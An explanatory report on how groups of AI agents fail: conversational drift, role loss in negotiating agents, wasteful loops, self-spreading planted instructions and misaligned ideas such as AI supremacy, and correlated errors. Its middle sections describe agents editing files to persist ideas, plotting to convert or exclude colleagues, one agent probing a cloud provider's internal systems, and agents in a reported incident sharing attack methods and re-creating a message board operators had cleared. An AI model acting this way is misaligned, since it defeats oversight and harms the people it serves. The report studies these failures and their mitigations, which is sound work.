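A long exchange between agents can go wrong even if they have no conflicting interests. A person talking to a model has a purpose, and at each turn can object, get bored or change the subject. When two agents talk only to each other, each output is the other's next input, so any tendency they share acts again at every turn.

### How a small tendency grows

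Let *x* be the level of some trait in the conversation, such as the share of each message that praises the other agent. Suppose each agent picks up the trait from the last message and adds a little of its own:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1 xₜ(1 − xₜ)

The growth depends on *x* because an agent amplifies the praise already there, and on 1 − *x* because a message can't be more than 100% praise. Starting from 5%, the level reaches 12% after 10 turns, 27% after 20, 49% after 30 and 73% after 40, and it passes 95% on turn 59. It never rises by more than 2.5 percentage points in a turn, so someone comparing two consecutive messages would notice nothing unusual. The growth rate is invented, as in the model of escalation.

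Now suppose that outside information, such as a customer's question or a failed test, removes a fraction *c* of the trait at every turn:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1 xₜ(1 − xₜ) − c xₜ

The level then settles at 1 − c/0.1. If *c* is 0.05, praise stops growing at 50% of each message, and if *c* is 0.1 or more, it dies out. A task with a definite end also helps, because praise never gets past 27% in a conversation that finishes after 20 turns. A partner with a different tendency helps too. If one agent amplifies praise at a rate of 0.1 and the other dampens it at 0.05, praise takes about four times as long to go from 5% to 95%.

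### Copies of Claude with nothing to do

The system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on testing that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes conversations without any of these brakes. The experimenters connected two copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. One conversation contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji.

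Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from many different starting points. Ko and Geiping (2026) write in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that the whole progression occurred in more than 90% of the conversations, but Anthropic gives that figure only for the philosophical opening.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about 7 turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the spiritual stage. In the toy model, a trait that starts at 5% reaches only 9% after 7 turns.

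This is *topic drift*, a gradual change of subject that nobody asked for. It is harmless if the agents have no task. But Opus 4 also reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role. In one of them it began by planning a criminal network with cryptocurrency laundering and ended with poetry about a "gateless gate". Abandoning the plan does no damage, but the drift spoils the test because the tester can't learn whether the model would have finished the plan. In ordinary work, drift usually leaves a job unfinished, which becomes a safety problem if the job was to watch for something dangerous.

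Anthropic proposed no mechanism and wrote only that the state emerged "without intentional training". Ko and Geiping summarise two explanations by others. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in 2025 that each copy returns a slightly intensified version of its partner's positive tendencies, which is the process in the toy model. The other explanation is that training only loosely defines the assistant character that models are meant to play, and that without a human partner the model falls back on whatever training reinforced most. A 2026 study by Lu and colleagues supports part of this account. It identified a direction in models' internal activity along which they move away from the assistant character in long conversations, especially those about the model itself.

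The two explanations are compatible. Amplification can explain how extreme the ending is, but it would work equally well on a slight tendency to talk about any other subject, so the choice of subject must come from training.

Later models fit this picture, because their conversations still run down but end differently. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 self-conversations of 30 turns with each of several models:

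| Model | A common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual affirmations and cosmic symbols | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The spiritual ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those with Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Anthropic gives no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether the behaviour was deliberately trained out. Some pairs began by setting themselves a small task or question but drifted away from it within a few turns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on self-conversation.

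### A partner with a different tendency

Ko and Geiping had different models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one agent supporting a position and the other opposing it. They also had each model debate a copy of itself. These self-debates began alike but diverged, and each model's tended to end in its own characteristic style. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates, the endings were similar again. The pattern also appeared when neither agent had a side to defend.

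To measure influence, the experimenters used software that turns a message into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar messages lie close together. Let *s*ₐ be the position of model A's last message after a debate with its own copy, *s*ᵦ the same for model B, and *m* the position of A's last message after a debate with B. The pull on A is

α = (m − sₐ) · (sᵦ − sₐ) / |sᵦ − sₐ|²

The value α measures how far A moved towards B's usual ending, where 0 means no movement in that direction and 1 means the full distance. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, with an average of 0.67, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least, with 0.27. Models also moved a long way in directions that neither partner's usual ending would predict, so a mixed conversation is not simply an average of two styles.

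Some of this pull may not be real. The position *s*ₐ appears in both parts of the product, so if A's debate with its own copy happened to end in an unusual place, α comes out positive even if B had no influence. Another model's scores for conversational habits are easier to interpret. Claude Haiku's messages commented on the conversation itself far more than other models' did, and its partners picked up the habit. Anthropic found the same habit in a different experiment, where half of Haiku 4.5's conversations with itself were mainly about the conversation. Partners also picked up flattery, most strongly from GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite.

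Opinions, by contrast, did not become steadily more extreme when agents had no side to defend. Each model settled at its own level of support for the proposals and stayed there. The simple form of the toy model is therefore wrong for at least some traits, although the version with a brake would produce this result. A different partner can change where a conversation goes, but choosing one for that purpose requires knowing which agent will influence the other.

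### Agents that lose their role

In *role loss*, unlike topic drift, the conversation stays on its subject but an agent starts to act for the wrong side. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied this across more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer agent and a seller agent. The agents traded cars, hotel rooms or industrial supplies. Each had private instructions and its own tools, and could end the conversation at any time.

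In one example, a customer agent booking a hotel room began to talk like the hotel's staff and proposed a package. The seller agent accepted the deal without pointing out the role switch. A human hotel clerk would probably have asked what was going on.

The rate of role loss depended heavily on the model and on what the agents were trading:

| Model | Rate of role loss across the three trades | Average turn at which it began |
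|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% to 73% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 17% to 58% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% to 13% | about 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2% to 10% | about 3 |

Two Llama 3.1 models, one small and one medium-sized, had rates of 11.5% and 9.1%, lower than those of many larger models, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. GPT-4o graded the conversations and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150. That agreement is high enough to distinguish a rate of 70% from one of 10%, but grading errors could account for much of a rate as low as 2%.

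Across all models, role loss began at turn 7.6 on average, counting each agent's turns separately. Ko and Geiping cite a similar earlier result, in which an older Llama model talking to itself drifted from its assigned character within eight rounds. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the model's attention to its instructions may weaken as the conversation grows. But conversations with role loss lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so the failure typically came near the end, when the parties were settling terms. This makes it hard to tell whether role loss is due to the length of the conversation or the stage of the negotiation.

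Customer agents lost their role more often than sellers did. Shekkizhar and colleagues think this may be because training data favours the business side, and a model trained to serve customers has had little training in playing a customer. Once a customer agent writes a sentence that a seller would say, that sentence stays in its conversation history and makes another more likely. Rates of role loss were mostly lower between doctor and patient agents, where the difference in authority may keep the roles apart, though the smaller Llama model reached 30%.

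Role loss is a safety problem because the agent stops representing its principal while appearing to do its job. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the study looked for role loss only in those. A company checking only for completed bookings would therefore miss every case in the study, but the study can't establish whether role loss makes a deal more or less likely.

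The obvious remedies did little to keep agents in their roles. Models that reasoned before answering lost their role in 32.8% of cases, compared with 37.7% for the others, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Telling agents explicitly that they were not responsible for the hotel's revenue helped some models slightly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still lost its role in more than 60% of cases. Restating the agents' roles every few turns disrupted the conversation. All conversations were limited to 12 turns per agent, which was too long to prevent failures that began around turn 8.

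The best result came from requiring every reply to have two fields, one for the agent's role and one for its message. The model fills in the role first, so it is reminded whom it represents just before writing each message. This format adds almost no overhead, and it reduced role loss to about 9%. The test left out the Gemini models, which had some of the highest rates of role loss, so comparing 9% with the overall averages exaggerates the improvement.

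### Loops that use up resources

Two agents can also *loop*, staying on subject and in their roles but making no progress. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes such loops in a real business, a set of office vending machines that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs. In the project's second phase, the shopkeeper agent, Claudius, got a manager called Seymour Cash. The two ran on the same Claude model and discussed strategy in their own chat channel.

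Staff sometimes arrived in the morning and found that the agents had talked all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash declared an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, and Claudius replied with an ultimate final confirmation. The agents still used the vocabulary of sales targets, mixed with the cosmic language of the self-conversations. Having a task evidently didn't stop the drift, perhaps because "build the empire", as Cash had put it, has no end point.

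The manager, Cash, was also a poor check on the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic attributes the two agents' shared blind spots to their running on the same model. In terms of the toy model, Cash was meant to be the partner with a different tendency, but a new name and job title weren't enough to give it one.

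The harm from loops is mostly wasted money, and the waste grows faster than the conversation. If the software sends the model the whole history at every turn and each message has 200 words, the model processes about 1 million words over 100 turns and about 100 million over 1,000. The study *Agents of Chaos* describes an exchange between agents that went on for nine days. A loop can also become dangerous if it occupies an agent that others rely on for supervision or uses up a resource that people need.

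Agents need a working way to end a conversation if they are to escape a loop. Mythos Preview's copies often tried to say goodbye, but their conversations were fixed at 30 turns, so every farewell required another reply. One copy promised to let the next symbol be the last word, its partner thanked it, and they kept exchanging symbols. The fixed length therefore partly explains why they couldn't finish. Opus 4's early endings suggest that a working exit can prevent many loops, though it does less to prevent role loss, since the trading agents lost their roles despite having one.

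Cash and Claudius eventually stopped their nightly conversations after what Anthropic calls "more aggressive prompting", but Anthropic gives no figures for how well this worked. A limit on turns or spending enforced by ordinary code would be more dependable, because the code isn't prone to drifting or looping as the agents are. But it is hard to set the limit low enough to catch a loop without cutting off long but useful work. A limit also doesn't remove what the agents have already saved. In one message that night, Claudius counted 27 notes about the "ultimate journey", and any note that stays in memory can become part of an agent's input the next day.

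## How errors, instructions and aims spread through a group of agents

An error, instruction or aim *spreads* when it passes from one agent to others through messages or shared files. For example, a note that one agent saves in a shared file can become input for every other agent that opens the file.

### What can spread

Suppose a research agent misreads a table and reports that a supplier's prices rose by 40%, when they rose by 4%. A second agent uses the figure in the budget, and a third repeats it when summarising the budget for the board. The agents have unintentionally spread a *factual error*. Anyone with the original table can correct it.

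An attacker puts a *planted instruction* where an agent will read it, such as on a web page or in an email. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A *behaviour* can spread by example, as when an agent skips a check because other agents do. An *aim* is a goal that an agent adopts from other agents and pursues in its own way. Aims are the hardest of these to trace, because two agents with the same aim may act quite differently. Unlike an error such as a wrong price, an aim can also give an agent a reason to recruit others.

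Errors, instructions and aims can spread together. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, recounts that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, one agent passed on its methods and a mistaken idea of how their task was scored, and later agents accepted both.

### When spread continues

Call an agent that has adopted the item a carrier. Let *k* be the number of other agents each carrier reaches, and *p* the chance that any one of them adopts the item and passes it on. Each carrier then produces on average

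R = k × p

new carriers. After *n* steps, one original carrier has led to Rⁿ new ones, so spread grows if R is above 1 and fades if it is below. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases.

If *p* is 0.25, an item keeps spreading only if each carrier reaches more than four agents on average. If each reaches five, R is 1.25, and the tenth step produces about nine new carriers. If each reaches three, R is 0.75, and the total number of carriers, including the first, averages 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4.

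An item can die out even when R is above 1, because the first few carriers may convince nobody. With *k* at 5 and *p* at 0.25, this happens about 55% of the time if each agent responds independently. A few runs in which an item fails to spread are therefore only weak evidence that it can't spread. When an item does spread, its growth must eventually slow, because carriers increasingly reach agents that already have it.

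The topology sets *k*. In a chain, where each agent talks only to the next, *k* is 1 and R can't exceed 1. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the item has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten steps and about a 4% chance of surviving thirty. If a carrier can instead message 20 agents directly, the same 90% success rate produces 18 new carriers on average in a single step. A coordinator that exchanges messages with every other agent is therefore the most dangerous agent to compromise and the best place to put a check.

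In a densely connected group, an agent is more likely to receive the same message from several colleagues. If one message convinces an agent 10% of the time, five messages from different colleagues convince it 41% of the time, assuming their effects are independent. For factual errors, more connections also make it more likely that one of the agent's colleagues has seen the original data. It is unclear which effect is usually larger. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues both for the claim that dense networks spread errors less and for the opposite claim.

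### Instructions that copy themselves

Research on planted instructions that spread between language-model agents dates back to at least 2024, when Lee and Tiwari described prompts that copy themselves across connected agents much like a computer virus. In simulated populations of 10 to 50 agents, the number of agents carrying such a prompt followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Praise follows the same curve in the toy model of a two-agent conversation.

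As in Smallville, only memories that the software retrieved had any effect, and the spread died out unless the planted text inflated its own importance score. The models in these experiments are long out of date, so the infection rates are weak evidence about current agents, but newer work also finds that memory plays a role.

### Ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that spread because agents persuade one another. In their first set-up, six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns each. One started out committed to an idea and could only send messages. The other five had ordinary programming tasks.

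Two of the ideas, concern for the welfare of whales and of AI systems, were mostly benign. The other two, the supremacy of one country and of AI over humans, were misaligned. An automated search had selected versions of each idea that spread well, so the experiment shows what a persistent attacker might achieve, not how often such ideas arise by themselves. At the end, each agent learned that its context was about to disappear and had one turn to save what mattered to it. Another model then graded the saved notes from 0 to 3, and only agents whose notes scored 3 counted as carriers.

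The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The benign ideas spread much more widely, including among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which dropped their assigned work to plan software for translating whale calls.

The effects of the misaligned ideas were mostly confined to the project. Gemini agents often changed files so that the idea would persist, and often discussed how to convert or shut out colleagues who had not adopted it. Agents that had started without the idea also initiated these discussions. In one of 20 trials, however, an agent tried to contact the cloud provider's internal systems.

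In a second layout, the original carrier could reach only one agent, which could then reach the rest. Few agents adopted the ideas, because the ideas usually failed to spread past that first recipient. This suggests that much of the success in the first layout came from one determined carrier that could reach every other agent directly, which gives a high *k* for a single step but not sustained spread. However, the search had tuned the ideas for the first layout, so the comparison exaggerates how much protection the second one gives.

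### Spread over many steps

To measure *p* over a longer distance, Papadopoulos and colleagues paired a carrier with a fresh agent for ten turns each, erased both conversations, and then paired any new carriers with more fresh agents. So an idea could survive only in the files an agent had saved.

Some ideas passed through ten such steps, but they often changed as agents retold them in their own words and blended them with their existing instructions, usually making them milder. One version of the AI welfare idea lost its position on AI rights altogether. Infection rates did not fall as the content faded, so a group can end up passing on something that nobody introduced. Further searching found versions that kept most of their content, though many that looked promising over two steps lost theirs over ten.

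The experimenters also planted four instructions, each to carry out a specific action, ranging from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. All four spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, at rates that stayed roughly constant from step to step.

Agents passed the item on more often when they stored it in a file that the software inserted into their instructions at the start of every session. The agents could edit this file, an arrangement taken from OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. Carriers with the item in that file passed it on 55% of the time, compared with 17% for carriers with it only in other files. By the threshold rule, carriers in the first group need to reach two agents each to keep the spread going, and those in the second need to reach six. Preventing agents from rewriting their own instructions should therefore slow this kind of spread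 considerably.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and when it was the first carrier, it deleted the planted text and warned its partner. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy, was about as susceptible to the action instructions as Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that resists a repugnant ideology can evidently still follow a request that looks like routine maintenance.

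Agents with a task were harder to infect than idle ones, mostly because carriers got distracted and didn't pass the item on. The most effective protection was a short warning about self-spreading ideas, placed in the agents' instructions. It made them almost completely immune, even when the search was aimed at finding versions that could overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded the carrier to delete the item.

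The threshold rule also gives the number of agents that need this warning. If a share *v* of the population is immune, R falls to R(1 − v), which is below 1 when

v > 1 − 1/R

If each carrier reaches ten agents and *p* is 0.5, R is 5, so more than 80% of the agents must have the warning. A company can easily arrange this among its own agents, but it is much harder on an open network where thousands of people configure their agents separately.

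So far, open networks seem to have other protections. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a mock social network where ideas had to spread through posts, the same search found nothing that worked. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the idea. Only a version that relied partly on conventional malware had moderate success, and only with Gemini 3 Flash. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, they found several attempts to make ideas spread among agents but no evidence that any had been very successful. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

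### Drift towards antisocial answers

Agents can also influence one another when no one has planted anything for them to spread. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), groups of three agents played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or one of two related games. In every round, each agent sent one short message and then chose whether to cooperate with each of the others. Before and after the game, the agents answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism. The study covers more than 3,500 games.

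In some games all three agents had the same neutral instructions to be competitive players. In others, one agent's instructions also valued the well-being of others, and another's told it to win by any means, including lies. The table gives the change in Machiavellian answers, in percentage points, for the agent with neutral instructions:

| Model | Three neutral agents | Mixed group | Mixed group, instructions repeated | Mixed group, instructions and trait reminders |
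|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |

Competitive play alone shifted some of the answers, so only the difference between the first two columns could reflect contagion. That difference is large for Llama, moderate for DeepSeek and negligible for the other two. It is a difference in questionnaire answers, and the study doesn't show that the agents would treat anyone worse afterwards. In Zheng and colleagues' budget experiment, most of the shift in answers appeared without social contact, which is another reason for caution.

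Repeating an agent's instructions before every response often made the drift worse. Chang and colleagues explain that a model's good conduct depends partly on tendencies that its instructions never mention, so repeating the instructions doesn't reinforce those tendencies. A simpler explanation is that the repeated text told the agent it was a competitive game player, so the experiment may only show that frequent reminders to compete make a model more competitive. Repeating an instruction to be honest could reduce the drift.

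Their own remedy, *steering with implicit traits*, identifies the traits a model already shows strongly, then adds statements of those traits to the repeated instructions. It did better than repetition alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. But the statements came from the same collection as the test questions, and an agent that has just read that it believes in treating people kindly will probably agree when asked, whatever it would do in practice. The game results are a better sign. For three of the four models, agents with these reminders won more of their games than agents with only the repeated instructions, so the reminders don't seem to have made them easy to exploit.

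### Associations that no message mentions

The experiments by Weckbecker and colleagues use *subliminal* associations. In a given model, a particular number may be linked to an unrelated concept, so that text about the number makes the model more likely to name, say, a lion as its favourite animal. A filter that checks messages between agents for suspicious instructions or antisocial remarks would find neither in these experiments.

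The experimenters instructed the first of six agents in a chain to favour a number associated with an animal. All six ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and each talked only to its neighbours. The agents then answered questions about their favourite animal. The analysis left out the few conversations that mentioned the associated animal. Talking about any number changed the answers somewhat, so the fair comparison is with conversations about randomly chosen numbers. Compared with those, the first agent named lions 20 times as often, the second 6 times, the third 5 times and the last about twice as often. Of the ten animals tested, only three still showed a statistically significant increase at the end of the chain.

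A preference for lions is harmless, so Weckbecker and colleagues also tested truthfulness, using three agents and a set of questions about common misconceptions. Numbers linked to wrong answers lowered the first agent's accuracy by an average of 1.0 percentage point compared with numbers linked to right answers, and the third agent's by 0.4. These differences are statistically significant but tiny. Whichever number the conversations were about, they left accuracy about 5 to 8 points below the 78.7% the model scored with neutral instructions. A team worried about truthfulness would gain more from keeping irrelevant conversation out of its agents' contexts than from looking for hidden associations.

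The conference version of *Thought Virus* replaces "viral misalignment" in the subtitle with "spreading subliminal biases", which describes the evidence better. The associations differ between models, so a group that mixes several models should be harder to bias in this way. Someone may find a stronger association with something harmful, which is worrying because paraphrasing the messages or scanning them for forbidden content would probably not stop it from spreading.

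### Whether spread makes groups more ambitious

In all these experiments, someone decided at the start what would spread or which agent would be malicious. Anderson's essay *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, considers which aims would prevail if agents formed groups of their own accord. It argues that such groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they started from, and will therefore be more dangerous. The argument, whose core Anderson credits to a post by Hu and Mallen, has three steps, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

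Formation concerns which agents start a group. An ambitious goal takes more computing power and access than a single agent has, so an agent with such a goal is more likely to seek help. Consistent with this, agents in the Hugging Face incident seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck. However, they were stuck on obtaining the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, which Anderson concedes was an unambitious goal. He expects that as models improve, the agents that still get stuck will be those with the most ambitious goals. That would follow if people kept assigning the same tasks, but they tend to give better models harder work, and an agent can get stuck on a hard task without having an ambitious goal.

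In the second step, drift, goals change within a group. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, those with ambitious ones will want more influence and try harder to win others over. Anderson calls this step more speculative and notes that the Hugging Face group kept its original aim. He also says it is unclear whether ambitious misaligned goals spread more readily after accounting for how often agents try to spread them.

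That uncertainty matters because ambition affects both parts of R. It may raise *k*, the number of agents a carrier approaches, and lower *p*, the chance that each one agrees. Suppose an ambitious carrier approaches ten agents and convinces 5% of them, while a modest one approaches three and convinces 50%. R is 0.5 for the ambitious goal and 1.5 for the modest one, so the modest goal spreads more. The results of Papadopoulos and colleagues point in this direction, since misaligned ideas spread less well than benign ones and retelling usually made ideas milder. However, they varied how harmful an idea was, not how ambitious it was, and a benign idea, such as a plan to save every whale, can also be ambitious.

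The last step is selection. Monitoring and chance events destroy some groups, and the survivors will tend to have persistent, well-hidden goals. OpenAI once cleared the agents' message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. Anderson infers that surviving groups will also be more ambitious, but this doesn't follow, because a small goal can be just as persistent as a large one and is probably easier to hide. He also suggests that accounts of such incidents could enter training data and make later models more likely to form groups, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

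Chassang simulates selection in an economy of 100 farming agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Barley and hops farmers trade to make beer, then decide how much to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Each round, 40 farms close, and existing owners receive the replacements in proportion to their investment. A new farm inherits its owner's written principles. All farms begin with a rule to give humans at least half their beer.

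A farm that ignores the rule and keeps everything expands twice as fast as one that obeys it. If one farm in 100 did this and nothing else changed, such farms would be in the majority after about 15 rounds. Chassang therefore tried rules that let farms refuse to trade with selfish partners, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each set of rules:

| Starting rules | Share of beer that humans received | Trades completed |
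|---|---|---|
| Give half to humans | 14% | 99% |
| Also refuse partners that don't share | 22% | 92% |
| Also refuse partners that aren't selective themselves | 27% | 76% |
| The same, but less strict when others share little | 33% | 77% |

Sharing declined over time under all four sets of rules. A simplified model explains why strict refusal eventually fails. If sharers and selfish farms each trade only with their own kind, and *u* is the fraction of the population that is selfish, a selfish farm invests *u* on average and a sharing farm invests ½(1 − *u*), so the selfish farms expand faster once they exceed a third of the population. The less strict version does better because its farms give away less and refuse fewer trades when they are in the minority.

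Selection may not be the main reason for the decline. In every round, the software had a 25% chance of rewriting one of each farm's principles, of which there were up to ten, from scratch. A given principle therefore had a 2.5% chance of being lost per round. Even if every farm expanded equally fast, it would remain in about 8% of farms after 100 rounds. If nothing restored the rule, humans would receive about 5% of the beer over the last 20 rounds, close to the 6% that Chassang reports for the first three sets of rules. The differences between the sets of rules are more informative, because the rewriting was the same for all of them.

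The simulation also selects for expansion because Chassang designed it to copy the farms that invest most. If people instead copied the agents that served them best, selection could favour sharing. Chassang acknowledges that the agents in the Hugging Face incident are not known to have fully copied themselves. They passed on ideas and methods, and the theory of that kind of inheritance is less developed.

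Anderson himself cites the finding by Papadopoulos and colleagues that spread is currently easy to mitigate, but adds that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would really emerge among agents. The warning that worked so well was about ideas that promote their own spread, whereas agents on the Hugging Face message board found working solutions to a problem they already had. Some also took their peers' attacks as a reason to continue. Anderson notes that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it may influence a well-behaved agent much less. At least one agent read about the attack there, called it clearly unethical and declined to join.

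## How groups of agents reach wrong or identical decisions

People put hard questions to panels and juries partly because individual mistakes can cancel out. Suppose five judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are *independent*, so that one judge's mistake makes the others no more likely to be wrong. The majority is right if three, four or five judges are:

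10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If fifteen judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 95% of the time. But if all the judges are wrong on exactly the same questions, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many there are. Judges can make the same errors even if they never communicate, so stopping errors from spreading between agents doesn't solve the problem.

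### Why copies of a model make the same mistakes

Copies of one model give somewhat different answers because each output is a random draw, but they all draw from the same probabilities. A majority vote among them makes the model's usual answer more likely to be chosen, which improves accuracy only on questions where that answer is right. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of all questions and 45% of the time on the other, trickier half, for an average of 70%. A majority of five copies is right on 99.9% of the easy questions but only 41% of the tricky ones, so the average is still about 70%.

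*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the errors were among ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The agents bet on answers to questions about common misconceptions, and the market price served as the group's estimate. The correlation between two agents' errors averaged 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. By the formula for effective sample size, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.37 independent forecasters, and adding more copies could never raise that number above 1.43. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5 to 40 agents, while a single agent scored 70.2%. When copies of the same model answered separately, without a market, the correlation was still 0.59.

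Part of the similarity comes from preference optimisation, a training stage that makes a model more likely to give answers people prefer. In one family of open models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. The errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten different models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

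Using different models in a group may do less to prevent shared errors as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that counting the providers or model families in a group can overstate its diversity.

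Shared errors weaken any arrangement in which one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. They also simulated employers that used language models to choose the top quarter of applicants for interviews. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Choosing applicants at random would have left only 0.3% without one. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a good applicant whom the models misjudge has few other places to apply.

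Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether agreement is excessive depends on the baseline. Two independent judges who each have a 70% chance of being right on every question would agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions (0.7² + 0.3²). Two copies of a model that finds some questions easy and others tricky would agree on about 70%, and the extra agreement comes entirely from the difference in difficulty. The same problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so independent experts' errors would show some of that correlation too.

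When most agents in a group make the same error, the majority vote is wrong whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Replacing some of the copies with another model can correct mistakes peculiar to one model. If every model gets the question wrong, though, the group needs better information.

### Identical choices and congestion

Agents can also cause trouble by making the same choice, even when no individual choice is wrong. When Anthropic started 30 agents on building a game at the same moment, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could have discussed who would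 do what.

Agents that choose the same plan for using a limited resource can bring a system down, a more serious problem than choosing the same branch name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

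A simplified example shows how quickly this kind of congestion gets worse. Suppose ten agents share a line that can carry one request at a time, and simultaneous requests all fail. If each agent sends a request with probability *p* at any moment, the probability that exactly one does so, and gets through, is

10 × p × (1 − p)⁹

Suppose ten agents share a line that carries one message at a time, and each sends with probability *p* in a given time slot. The chance that exactly one sends, so that its message gets through, is 39% when *p* is 0.1 and 1% when *p* is 0.5. An agent alone on the line would do best to send constantly, but if all ten do so, nothing gets through. If every agent waits exactly one second after a failure, their messages collide again. Waiting a random time helps, provided the agents know roughly how many of them there are.

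Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such rules, but adds that whether this works would depend on the model and the agents' instructions. If the queue enforced a limit, the agents would not need to agree.

Agents given identical instructions don't always do identical work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Agents running on Mythos Preview specialised in different kinds of flaw and found 266 flaws. Agents that searched separately, each in an assigned part of the code, found 21 using about a quarter as much computation. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods. About half of the group's finds were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw, so the experiment is better evidence that a group can divide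 up its work than that it is more efficient.

Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation. The agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also acted alike when they all defected at once.

### Whom to believe

A group whose members have different information can still decide badly if they give the wrong weight to one another's reports. Anthropic tested this in two ways.

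In the first test, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Its only information came from four scripted scouts. Their reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. The listener's instructions didn't indicate that a scout might be unreliable, so it had to notice the contradictions itself.

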